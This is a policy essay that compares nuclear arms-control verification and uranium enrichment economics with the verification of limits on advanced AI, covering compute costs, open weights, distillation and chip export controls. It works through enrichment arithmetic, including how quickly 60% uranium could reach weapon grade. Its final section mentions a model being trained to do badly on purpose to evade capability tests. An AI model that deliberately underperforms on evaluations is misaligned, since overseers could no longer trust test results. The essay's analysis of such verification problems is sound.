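Earlier safeguards did much worse. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while members of the NPT, and four of them (Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria) built secret facilities that routine inspections did not reveal. The inspectors' main success was in North Korea, where they found on their first visits that the country had processed more plutonium than it had admitted. Even so, no state has acquired a nuclear weapon while bound by the treaty not to, as North Korea left the treaty before acquiring one.

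The clean record of the strongest systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because so few states have tested them. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that appears to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol, which Iran never formally brought into force. Iran denies that it sought a weapon. Inspectors took samples at three suspect sites and found processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain, but it is unclear how long after the suspected work they found it. A system that has caught three serious attempts out of three may be excellent, but a system that catches only half of all attempts would also produce that record one time in eight.

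A perfectly hidden programme would not appear in the count, but Baker thinks there have probably not been many. States that want a bomb to deter others or gain prestige have reason to announce it, and new governments often expose what their predecessors hid.

### Did Moscow cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) read the history very differently. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* calls the Soviet and Russian record of compliance "extremely poor". In their view, dictatorships take advantage of the promises that states with the rule of law keep.

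The critics can cite real cases. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972. It also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned.

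Of these cases, only the cruise missile involves one of the three missile treaties that Baker counts as having extensive verification. It is also the only allegation of serious, secret cheating that he finds under those treaties. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied on satellites. Even the cruise missile dates from after the INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, when checks were weaker. American officials later said that Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some other types, and at short range from a mobile one. They had to combine evidence from both kinds of test to see the violation. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, but he calls the timing ambiguous.

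The critics are right that Moscow was willing to cheat, and it seems to have cheated most where the checks were weakest. That does not prove that inspections deterred cheating, because the treaties with the most inspections date from the end of the Cold War, when Moscow also had less reason to cheat.

Dodge and Hochberg make a stronger case about enforcement, which failed in two cases where inspectors had done nothing wrong. After the First World War, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did little about it. Russia denied violating the INF Treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019, which left both sides free to build the missiles it had banned.

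### New START and Iran lose their inspectors

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead, and New START expired on 5 February 2026, along with its limits and inspection rights. Each side can still watch the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but neither has the right to inspect the other's missiles to count their warheads.

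The IAEA has lost track of material in Iran that it used to measure closely. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

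The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A deal signed in Cairo in September was meant to bring them back, but Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. Newsday reported that by February 2026 inspectors had returned at least once to every site that the bombs had missed, except for a power plant still under construction. The visits stopped after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

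Since then, inspectors have visited only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, in early June and again in mid-September. Between those visits, the UK government (2026) complained to the agency's board that Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility during the latest reporting period. In November, Murphy (2026) reported that Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in June 2025 or said what had happened to the enriched uranium. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material.

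Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran argues that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities again, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported. It also worries that information given to inspectors could leak. But its cooperation had been declining for years before the strikes. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement the day before the bombing began.

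### What the successes depended on

The missile treaties limited large objects, at most a few thousand on each side. A long-range missile needs a silo, a submarine or a very large lorry, and the monitors at Votkinsk could let through anything too small to hold one. Nuclear material is much harder to count. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would fit in a large mug, so inspectors depend on its radiation and the particles it leaves behind. The test-ban network's task is the easiest of the three, because any sizeable nuclear explosion shakes the ground.

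Experience also mattered, as each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one. Safeguards began with a few research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The two superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before risking them on the long-range weapons that mattered most. In the early days, governments would have considered an unannounced inspection an unacceptable violation of their sovereignty, but the IAEA now carries them out at some enrichment plants.

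Governments accepted verification only with conditions. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers offered to open their own commercial plants to inspectors too. START I let either side suspend almost all verification in a crisis while it moved its forces to safety.

A government can also back out after agreeing to limits. North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT a few weeks later, and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

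## Why did cost keep weapon-grade uranium scarce?

A government that has expelled its inspectors still needs the material for a bomb, which is the hard part to get. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, reports that the basic principles of bomb design had been public for decades and that a competent team could trust a simple bomb without a nuclear test. The simplest kind fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and the United States dropped one on Hiroshima without having detonated one before. A state can also finish the other parts of the weapon while it waits for the uranium or plutonium.

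The Manhattan Project spent far more on producing nuclear material than on designing bombs. It had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, which made plutonium, accounted for 84% of that. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4%.

### The work of enrichment

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need 3–5% uranium-235, and weapons need about 90%. The two isotopes are chemically identical, and their masses differ by only 1.27%, as the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* explains. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and use this difference in mass to separate the isotopes. One pass through a machine barely changes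 the mixture, so they connect many machines in a chain called a cascade. An enriched stream (the product) leaves at one end and a depleted stream (the tails) at the other.

The separative work unit, or SWU, measures the effort. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, gives the standard formula:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

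P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is the "value function", which is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either isotope, so the formula measures how much sorting the plant has done.

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium at 90% from natural uranium (0.711%, to be more exact) and leaves 0.3% in the tails. The uranium-235 that goes in must equal what comes out, so the plant needs

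F = (0.9 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218 kg

of feed, and it leaves 217 kg of tails. The values are V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869. The work is therefore

1 × 1.758 + 217 × 5.771 − 218 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU

One significant quantity, the IAEA's rough measure of the material needed for one bomb, is 25 kg of uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Producing it takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort. *HALEU* (Carlson 2024) gives figures of 5,370 SWU and 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium.

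Most of this work comes early, when the plant still has a lot of uranium-238 to remove. The table applies the formula to the same kilogram, assuming later stages return their depleted uranium to the start once its uranium-235 content has fallen to the natural level.

| Uranium-235 | Uranium still in process | Work done so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
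| 5% | 20.8 kg | 150 SWU | 78% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177 SWU | 92% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 189 SWU | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

A state with a stock of reactor fuel at 5% has therefore already done more than three-quarters of the work. It can save more if it has fuel to waste. Carlson finds that if it throws away the leftovers at 2% instead of recycling them, a significant quantity takes 815 kg of fuel but only 835 SWU, 16% of the work needed from natural uranium. From 60%, the level of Iran's missing stock, the formula gives about 114 SWU. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year could do that in eight or nine days, once its operators had set up the machines for it.

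### The diffusion plants

Early centrifuges kept breaking down, so the Manhattan Project relied mainly on two other methods. At Oak Ridge, the Y-12 plant separated the isotopes with electromagnets, a technique Iraq later revived. The K-25 plant used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force the gas through porous barriers and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often.

Diffusion needs enormous plants because each barrier enriches the uranium only slightly. A stage's separation factor is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the richer stream divided by the same ratio in the poorer one. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (Physics Today, 2008) put it at no more than 1.004 for diffusion and 1.2 to 1.5 for a centrifuge. Enriching natural uranium to 90% means raising the ratio from about 1:140 to 9:1, or roughly 1,260-fold. That takes nearly 1,800 stages at a factor of 1.004, but only about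 27 at 1.3. Real cascades need more stages than this simple calculation suggests, and Wood, Glaser and Kemp give 30–40 for an early centrifuge.

President Roosevelt approved the K-25 uranium enrichment plant in December 1942, when it was estimated to cost $100 million to build, according to a U.S. Department of Energy history. By the end of 1945, building and running it had cost $512 million. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes a passage by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, which says the plant covered 44 acres under one roof and employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak.

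Reed checked the records for *Kilowatts to Kilotons* and found that Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of American electricity in August 1945, most of it for the electromagnets at Y-12. A popular claim puts the wartime share at a seventh. Reed suspects that the colonel who started this claim was thinking of the regional power company's capacity, not the nation's.

The diffusion plants of the Cold War were much bigger. By the early 1960s, the government had invested $1.64 billion in the plants at Oak Ridge and Paducah, Kentucky. These plants had about 420 acres of process buildings and used about twice as much electricity as New York City, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *A look back at Union Carbide’s [first] 20 Years in Nuclear Energy* (2012). A third plant, at Portsmouth, Ohio, cost another $750 million. By then, better barriers and compressors had saved several billion dollars compared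 with copying K-25.

All five declared nuclear powers developed diffusion to enrich uranium, but few other countries could have afforded it. La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity* describes a French plant that needed three or four nuclear reactors to power it at full capacity. While diffusion was the only practical method, its electricity use made enrichment too expensive for medium-sized countries.

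### Centrifuges make the plant small

A gas centrifuge is a tall, thin tube that spins very fast in a vacuum. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and a gentle circulation carries the lighter ones to one end, where a scoop collects them. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, helped Soviet engineers make a simple and reliable version. After his release in 1956, American intelligence officers intercepted him, and he repeated the work at the University of Virginia.

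Modern centrifuges use about 50 kWh per SWU, while diffusion used 2,500. This reduces the electricity needed for one significant quantity from 13.4 million kWh to about 270,000. At 600 kWh a month per home, the first amount would power nearly 1,900 homes for a year and the second 37.

In February 1960, engineers at Union Carbide, the company that ran the Oak Ridge plant, estimated what other countries would need to make 50 kg of highly enriched uranium-235 a year. *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons* (Levin, Hatch and Von Halle, 1960) compared an existing German centrifuge with a faster one that the engineers expected within three years. For an industrial country such as Sweden, a plant with 2,400 of the German machines would cost about $44 million, and one with 1,200 of the faster machines about $9 million. A country with little industry, such as Egypt, would pay about $62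 million or $13 million, and would have to buy the centrifuges and hire advisers abroad. The plant with 2,400 machines would need 3 megawatts of power and half an acre of land. The diffusion plants produced far more uranium, so their total costs are not directly comparable, but even a small useful diffusion plant would have needed more than half an acre.

The engineers expected a first weapon after about five years in an industrial country and eight in a poor one. Four years later, Union Carbide raised the estimates to eight years for an industrial country and about nine for a poor one, although an industrial country that knew of the American work might still need only five. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, also cites Kemp's account that when the company tried the job itself, a team of no more than 15 people had a working cascade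 within 15 months.

Centrifuges have improved greatly since then. The outputs in the table are Glaser's estimates. The last column divides Carlson's 5,370 SWU by each output, using the midpoint where Glaser gives a range.

| Centrifuge | Period | SWU a year per machine | Machines for one significant quantity a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zippe's | 1940s–50s | 0.44 | 12,200 |
| Early Dutch design (Pakistan's P-1) | 1960s–70s | 2–3 | 2,150 |
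| Early German design (Pakistan's P-2) | 1960s–70s | 5–6 | 980 |
| European TC-12 | 1990s | 40 | 134 |
| European TC-21 | 2000s | 100 | 54 |
| American AC100 | 2000s | 330 | 16 |

A centrifuge's output rises steeply with its rotor speed, and the rotor's material limits how fast it can spin before it breaks. Aluminium rotors can reach about 350 metres a second, special steel about 500, and carbon fibre much more. This is why exporters watch sales of strong alloys and carbon fibre, even though both have many harmless uses.

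Smaller plants are also harder to find. Wood, Glaser and Kemp calculate that a diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square metre. A centrifuge plant uses about 160, similar to a restaurant, so infrared cameras cannot pick it out. Most of its pipes are below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks out, too little to detect from more than a few kilometres away.

### A. Q. Khan's network

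Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. In 1974, the year India exploded its first nuclear device, he gained access to classified designs for centrifuges with an output of 2–5 SWU a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. He copied the blueprints and took them home. Pakistan bought equipment with both civil and military uses from many suppliers, built a secret plant at Kahuta and made the uranium for its first bomb there. The United States and its allies tried to stop or delay the programme, but the National Security Archive calls their effort half-hearted, because Cold War priorities came first.

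Khan later sold old Pakistani parts and blueprints on the black market. Iran received its first drawings and components in 1987, and Libya and North Korea also obtained centrifuge technology from him. Iraq turned him down because it suspected a trap. Libya's purchase came with a plan for 5,832 P-1 centrifuges. Glaser calculated that they could have made 88.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for three bombs. About two-thirds of the centrifuges would have been used only to enrich natural uranium to 3.5%. Libya gave up the project under British and American pressure, and most of the equipment went to the United States.

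Iran had the drawings, but it didn't begin testing its first complete cascade of 164 machines until April 2006, 19 years after its first delivery. The test produced tiny amounts of low-enriched uranium. Some of that delay was political, because Iran had suspended enrichment for more than two years while it negotiated. But even with outside help, Iran took far longer than the eight or nine years that Union Carbide had predicted for the least industrial states.

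### How much did cost achieve?

Nobody sells weapon-grade uranium to a new nuclear power at market prices, so the state has to build its own plant, usually in secret. At Carlson's 2024 prices for reactor fuel ($175 per SWU, and $280 per kilogram for natural uranium and its conversion to gas), one significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb, would cost about $2.6 million. The Office of Technology Assessment put a minimal programme at hundreds of millions of dollars. A full-scale secret programme without foreign expertise could cost 10 to 50 times as much as a minimal one, and Iraq had spent more than 20 times the minimum before the Gulf War.

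Iraq's spending shows that cost alone does not stop a determined government, and Pakistan succeeded with far less money than the first nuclear powers. Cost did slow programmes down, and when enrichment relied on gaseous diffusion, high cost also meant a programme too large to hide. Centrifuges made programmes much easier to hide, and Iran kept its own secret for more than 15 years.

Part of the barrier survived because better machines reduce the cost of a SWU but not the number of SWU needed to make a bomb's worth of uranium. That number depends only on the concentrations and quantities in the formula. A state can lower it a little by using more natural uranium and leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. For each kilogram of product, using 280 kg of natural uranium instead of 218 reduces the work required from 193 SWU to 165.

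Safeguards help keep weapon-grade uranium expensive to make. A state that can secretly divert reactor fuel enriched to 5% needs only 835 SWU to produce a significant quantity. If inspectors would notice the loss, a hidden plant has to start from natural uranium and do more than six times as much work. Wood, Glaser and Kemp suggest storing enriched uranium away from the plant as an oxide, which centrifuges cannot use directly, and tracking natural uranium once it is converted to gas. Neither measure would stop a state from breaking out with a very large civil plant, which could enrich natural uranium fast enough without starting from enriched material.

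Export controls restrict access to the machines. Several industrial countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, after India's nuclear test, and agreed to restrain exports of enrichment and reprocessing equipment. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group extended its controls to many goods that also have civil uses. Complete plants became very hard to buy, so states had to collect parts and build their own.

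Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that export controls still matter much. He argues that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. By contrast, *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make the machines by themselves and turned to foreign suppliers. These four are the better test of export controls because they are the kind of state the controls are meant to stop. But a state may buy parts because that is faster, so their purchases do not prove that they could not have built centrifuges alone.

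Kemp has better support for his claim that policy should pay more attention to why states want the bomb. In 1960, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission thought that 20 to 30 countries, besides West Germany and the United States, had the skills to develop centrifuges. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and some of those started with plutonium. Most of the countries that could have afforded a small centrifuge plant never tried to build a bomb with one. Those that did try needed years, which gave other governments time to respond, though they made little use of it in Pakistan's case.

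## Why may cost not keep advanced AI scarce?

Making a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU), the same as in 1945. But the compute needed to reach a given AI ability falls every year, and the finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Meanwhile, the leading companies spend more each year. These trends are compatible because "the cost of AI" can mean the cost of building the world's most capable model, matching that model a year or two later, or running it.

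### Being first

Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Some of this money pays for serving customers, so these figures overstate the cost of training one model.

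The cost of training leading models keeps rising because more compute is still the main way to get a better model, as Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues. When methods improve, the leading companies train a better model instead of training the same one for less. A company with a constant budget would therefore build better models every year but still fall further behind the leaders.

The frontier has also been moving faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, where lower means better prediction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code after pretraining, the first stage of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year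 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This does not mean that training became seven times as efficient. A model can predict text better because of more compute or better methods, and a plot of scores against dates cannot separate the two. One mundane explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the pace should slow once that backlog of research is used up. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he released Anthropic's own curve.

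### Catching up

A developer that only wants to match an existing model can do so with less compute by using better algorithms, better data and earlier developers' published work. Researchers call this fall in compute "catch-up" progress, and their estimates of it vary widely. A cautious estimate is that the compute needed falls threefold a year. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a far higher figure, and several of the ability levels it examines show falls of 16- to 26-fold. According to a reply to the post, its estimate is too high, but threefold is too low. Estimates based only on pretraining leave out the gains from later training and from copying other models' answers. Estimates based on test scores can be too high, because developers can tune a model to a test.

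The table shows how much compute an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need later at two of these rates. It also gives the number of chips needed to do that work in 90 days if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Years from now | FLOP, falling threefold a year | Chips | FLOP, falling 16-fold a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 |
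| 2 | 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 4 × 10²³ | 126 |
| 3 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 2 × 10²² | 8 |

If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the cost in the threefold case falls from about $140 million to $5 million in three years. Cheaper chips would reduce it further.

The last row's figure of eight chips is probably too low. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements work well only in large training runs. In his invented example, a design called mixture of experts makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. A follower whose runs shrink every year would lose part of the benefit that the leaders measured in their large runs.

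Even at the threefold rate, parties to a treaty that capped training at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years to keep the same ability out of reach. Inspectors would then be looking for projects with 1,200 chips instead of 32,000.

### Running a finished model

The price of using AI has also fallen fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

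The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new, by 66% a quarter, and two years later it falls by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive. Part of the fall would then be in profit margins, not in the resources used. A reader of their article raised the opposite problem, that AI companies make losses and may be subsidising their users. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower figure, five- to tenfold a year, and attributes the fall to competition and hardware as well as better algorithms.

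All of these figures are prices for using a model, and none shows the cost of training one. The price of use still affects who can use a dangerous ability once a model with that ability is on sale.

Someone who has the weights can also run the model privately. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which are public. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable hard drive, and a server would need roughly ten Nvidia H200 chips to hold them in memory. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so the hardware would cost several hundred thousand dollars, which a small company or a well-funded criminal group could afford. Renting is cheaper. But ten chips run only one copy of the model, for a modest number of users. A state that wants to run millions of copies at once for research or cyberattacks still needs a very large data centre.

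### How abilities spread

Published research is the oldest way for AI methods to spread between developers. Muon, a training technique developed in a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The leading American companies now publish less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. Such secrecy slows the spread of methods, but it also makes it harder to check what a company is doing.

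When a company releases a model's weights, others get the trained model without having to train it themselves. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models trail closed ones by finding the first day a publicly sold closed model matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind the real frontier.

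Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a delay of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where a dangerous ability matters most directly. Models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

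Governments could limit this route by banning open weights. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, Mozilla reports. A ban would affect only future models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

A developer can also learn from a closed model without seeing its weights. In distillation, it sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, so it doesn't have to discover for itself how to get good ones. A White House memorandum in 2026 accused foreign actors, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to do this to American models, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). It is hard to close off access to a product sold to millions of customers. Dodge and Hochberg cite reports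 that after OpenAI barred access from China, customers there kept using its models through Microsoft's cloud service, and some did so to train models for sale.

Stealing a model's weights would save the most money. After A. Q. Khan stole blueprints, Pakistan still needed years of work to produce any enriched uranium, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished model at once. The thief would still need chips to run it, and the copy would go out of date as the owner built newer models.

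The combined effect is uncertain. Gan models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and closes roughly a tenth of the remaining gap each month by picking up the leader's knowledge. In his example, this spread of knowledge provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start. That figure comes from Gan's assumption that the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, not from measurement. The model is more useful for showing that as the follower catches up, it has less left to copy and depends more on its own research and chips.

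### Chips are harder to copy than centrifuges

Union Carbide's team of 15 had a working centrifuge cascade in 15 months. Nobody has made an advanced AI chip with so small a team in so little time. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips. It prints their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML relies on its own specialised suppliers. A state building the whole supply chain alone would have to master lithography, chip design, advanced packaging and much else, and then produce chips in large numbers with few defects.

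Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that these chokepoints will last another five to ten years. They think strict controls could make the chokepoints last ten years, and that the advantage would disappear much sooner without those controls. The estimates deserve some caution because they are arguing for such controls and acknowledge that Claude largely wrote this part of their article.

The number of chips needed raises the barrier. Pakistan needed only enough centrifuges for a few bombs, and it could use poor ones if it waited longer. A country that wants to lead in AI has to match an opponent whose stock of chips keeps growing. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

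China is the best test. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so Huawei would need about 14 such sites to match it. A 14-fold shortage amounts to a delay of about 2.4 years if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and less than one year if it falls 16-fold. China has other data centres, so comparing these two sites is a poor guide to the national totals, but it gives an idea of what Chinese chips can do so far.

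Chinese models lag by much less than 2.4 years. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on Raschka's measure, and Fudan University cites a Stanford report in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on a popular ranking in March 2026. Chinese developers have evidently made up for much of their shortage of compute through copying, good engineering or foreign chips. None of these fully replaces compute. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

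### Export controls, their leaks and their loosening

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since 2022. The controls have probably contributed to China's shortage of compute, but the United States would have had more compute than China even without them, because its private investment in AI is about 23 times as high, according to Fudan University. The controls also hurt Nvidia, whose revenue from China reportedly fell from more than 20% of its total to around 5%.

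Chinese buyers have found ways around export controls on chips. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where AI servers containing restricted Nvidia chips would end up. Buyers can also rent chips located abroad, which controls on physical shipments don't cover. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than fifty public tender documents, which found that at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

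In January 2026 Washington loosened the rules to allow some sales if the US government received a share of the revenue and the chips passed through the United States for testing. By mid-May, according to Reuters reporting cited by Fudan University, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. The H200 is a good chip but no longer Nvidia's best. If ten companies had bought the maximum, China would have received 750,000, slightly fewer chips than Broadcom shipped in one quarter.

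As of 25 May, Nvidia had delivered none of the chips. Donald Trump said the Chinese had chosen not to buy because "they want to develop their own". Fudan University blames the American conditions, which raised fears in China that someone might tamper with the chips or install a back door during testing. Both explanations may be true. Chinese-made chips already accounted for more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025, and a government that expects to lose access again has good reason to keep that share growing. The controls therefore slow China down now but may also become ineffective sooner.

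Congress was meanwhile moving in the opposite direction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Controls on this equipment are more durable than controls on chips. A lithography machine is the size of a bus, so it is harder to smuggle than servers hidden in a shipment, and it needs its maker's engineers to keep it working.

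### Whom cost still excludes

Individuals and small groups cannot afford to train a frontier model, and that will remain true while the leaders' budgets keep growing. But cost does little to stop them from using one. They can rent the hardware to run an open model that trails the best public ones by about three months overall, or six to seven in cybersecurity. They lack the newest abilities mainly because a few companies keep their weights private and restrict their services.

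Most states and ordinary companies are in a similar position, except that they can also train their own models. They cannot afford to lead, which costs tens of billions of dollars a year. But even at the cautious rate of progress, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would be 27 times cheaper in three years, and nearly any government could afford it. Medium-sized countries could not count on a similar fall in the cost of gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium.

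For China, money is a smaller obstacle than chips. The chip shortage limits how many large experiments its companies can run and how many copies of a model they can run at once, but their models are still at most a few months behind on public tests. The shortage could last five to ten years if the estimates that Dodge and Hochberg cite are right and the allies enforce their export controls. It could end sooner if Washington keeps approving sales or China's own factories improve quickly.

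These delays all come from a period when the leaders were advancing quickly and followers had plenty to copy. If an agreement stopped the leaders, followers would have fewer new methods to read about and no stronger model to distil. They would have to do more of the work themselves, which would take large numbers of advanced chips.

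## What could inspectors count in place of uranium and missiles?

Inspectors need to count something that a forbidden project cannot do without, which for a bomb is enriched uranium or plutonium. Governments that want to limit AI care mostly about what a finished model can do, which is hard to measure and easy to conceal. Inspectors could instead count training runs, data centres or chips. Each is easier to count than the one before but gives inspectors less information about the danger.

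### From test scores back to chips

A government institute or an independent evaluator could test a model and compare its score with an agreed ceiling. The tester would have to confirm that it had the right model, because a developer might hand over a weaker one or train the model to do badly on purpose. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the tests inside protected hardware that can show whether the weights being tested are the ones the developer uses. They warn that existing chips may not withstand a determined state, and that the science of testing is too young to establish many important properties. By the time a test shows that a model exceeds the ceiling, the developer has also already built it and may have copied it.

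A cap on FLOP applies earlier, but no instrument can measure FLOP from outside, so the developer reports the size of a run and inspectors check the report against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre's operator logs the chips' work to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. The rule also has to define a run, and it should count both stages towards the same total if a developer stops just below the cap and resumes training from the same weights a month later. Even a perfect count would miss gains in ability from better methods.

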